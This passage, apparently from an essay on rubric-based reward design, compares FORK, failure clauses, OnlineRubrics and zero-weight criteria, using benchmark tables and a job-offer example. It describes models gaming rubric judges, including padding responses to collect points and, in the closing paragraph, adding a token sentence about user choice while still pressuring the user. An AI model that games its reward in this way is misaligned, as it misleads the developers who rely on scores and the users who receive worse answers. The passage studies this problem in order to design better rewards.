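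Ryu and colleagues' own remedy, called FORK, measures padding directly. A model splits each response into units of about one sentence and matches them to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and in the simplest version

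reward = 2 × precision × rubric score ÷ (precision + rubric score)

Three sentences that make the same point each get a third of the credit, so repeating a point can lower precision. Meeting more criteria can't make up for very low precision.

FORK raised the win rate to 68.0% while keeping most of the improvement in the rubric score. The paper's abstract gives 10.6% as the starting point, but in its results that figure is the win rate of the method that adds criteria during training. With different judging instructions, the FORK model still won 84.8% of comparisons, so its success did not depend on one judging prompt.

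But FORK can penalise a response for content that the rubric omits. Suppose responses A and C each have nine correct sentences that match the three original job-offer criteria, and C has a tenth telling the user that the choice is theirs. Both get a standard rubric score of 1.00. The tenth sentence matches no criterion, so FORK counts it as unnecessary, which lowers C's precision to 0.9 and its reward to 1.8 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.95. A, which doesn't mention the user's choice, gets a reward of 1.00. Developers should therefore fill known gaps in the rubric before using FORK.

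*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups the criteria and gives each group a failure clause, a condition that cancels all of the group's points. For example, delaying urgent care could cancel every point in a group about treatment, so extra advice could not earn those points back. Recommending a needless high-risk test hardly changed the ordinary reward but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points. The clauses had a smaller effect on training, where removing them lowered the appropriateness score from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference that chance could explain. Someone still has to think of each condition. In the job-offer rubric, a failure clause against pressuring the user would protect autonomy only after the rubric's author had noticed that autonomy was missing.

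### Adding criteria during training

Some faults appear only as a model learns to score well. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore update the rubric during training. Their method, OnlineRubrics, works as follows for each prompt:

1. The model in training writes eight responses, and an earlier version of it writes another eight.
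2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric does not cover.
3. It turns the important differences into new criteria with positive weights.
4. A further step removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
5. The judge scores the responses with both the old criteria and the new ones.

Rezaei and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, starting from human-written rubrics. The table shows results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of user requests. The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

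| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With fixed general criteria added | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

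The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points, but by no more than 3.5 points after correction for length. In Ryu and colleagues' medical test, adding criteria for new faults found during training raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 10.6% and did not stop the padding, as responses were still more than three times as long as the original model's.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They prove that missing criteria cause an error in a training update no larger than the sum of the absolute values of their true weights, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. If autonomy is the only missing criterion and deserves 3 points, adding it with that weight reduces this limit to zero. The proof assumes that the listed criteria have the right weights, and it does not cover the harm from adding a criterion that doesn't belong.

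In OnlineRubrics, o3-mini selects which differences between two responses matter and how many points each is worth. It is instructed to base every new criterion on one of the responses and not on its own knowledge. If both responses tell the user to take the job, o3-mini has no difference from which to write a criterion about leaving the choice open. If only one does, the new criterion could reward either leaving the choice open or being decisive. The themes that Rezaei and colleagues report in the new criteria include evidence, practicality and organisation, but not autonomy.

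*DR Tulu* (2025), a system that answers research questions by searching the web, also updates its rubrics during training. According to Ryu and colleagues, its new criteria cover useful content that the searches find and undesirable behaviour in the model's responses. Searching provides ideas for criteria from outside the responses, although a search about job offers might never turn up the question of who should decide.

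When criteria are added during training, an outsider can't reconstruct the reward from the original rubric. Adding eight criteria per prompt on each of three passes through Rezaei and colleagues' 1,500 general prompts would produce about 36,000 criteria. The developer would have to keep and publish a log of them, preferably grouped by topic. People could then review the most common kinds and test samples on responses before adopting them, as RubricCraft and Mubric do with their repairs.

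### Listing the value with a weight of zero

A developer may decide that a value should earn no points. It can record that decision with an entry such as this one for the job-offer rubric:

"Leaves the decision to the user: 0 points. People who ask whether to take a job want an answer, and a separate test checks whether responses pressure users."

The score is the same as before, but a critic can now check whether these users want an answer and whether the other test exists.

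The entry should also give the value's effective weight if the developer has measured it. That weight is negative when A and B are the only responses, so listing only zero would hide a penalty. The entry belongs in the documentation, not in the judge's instructions, where it might influence a judge that gives one overall score and would require an extra call with no benefit from a judge that assesses each criterion separately.

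Standard rubric formats have no place for a criterion with zero weight. PRBench's scale skips zero, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* defines a rubric as a list of criteria with nonzero weights. Outside rubrics, OpenAI reported rejecting some public suggestions for its Model Spec on grounds of principle or feasibility, and Johnson and colleagues explained why they left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed. These are partial precedents, because critics can dispute both decisions even though neither is recorded as a zero-weight criterion.

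Stating that a criterion has zero weight takes little effort, so a developer might do that instead of making a better repair. A long list of rejected values could also lead readers to think the author had considered everything, much as the shortened fault trees misled students.

### When to leave the gap

Leaving a gap is sometimes better than filling it, even when the missing criterion matters. For example, a rubric that rewards accuracy may already indirectly reward citing sources, so a separate criterion for citations could count the same quality twice.

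A gap may also do less harm than a criterion that judges can't apply reliably. In the job-offer example, a judge that was right 75% of the time would still put A ahead on average after the author added the 3-point criterion. But it would give two equally respectful responses different verdicts 37.5% of the time, moving their scores 0.23 apart. Clearer wording might solve the problem. Until then, the developer could state that the criterion has zero weight, give the judge's error rate as the reason, and have people check a sample of responses for pressure on the user.

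The right choice may differ between a benchmark and a training reward. Random errors by the judge largely average out when a benchmark covers thousands of responses. In training, however, a model can learn which phrases earn points. If the judge accepts "The choice is yours" as proof of respect for the user's decision, the model may add that sentence to every answer and press the user just as hard elsewhere in it.
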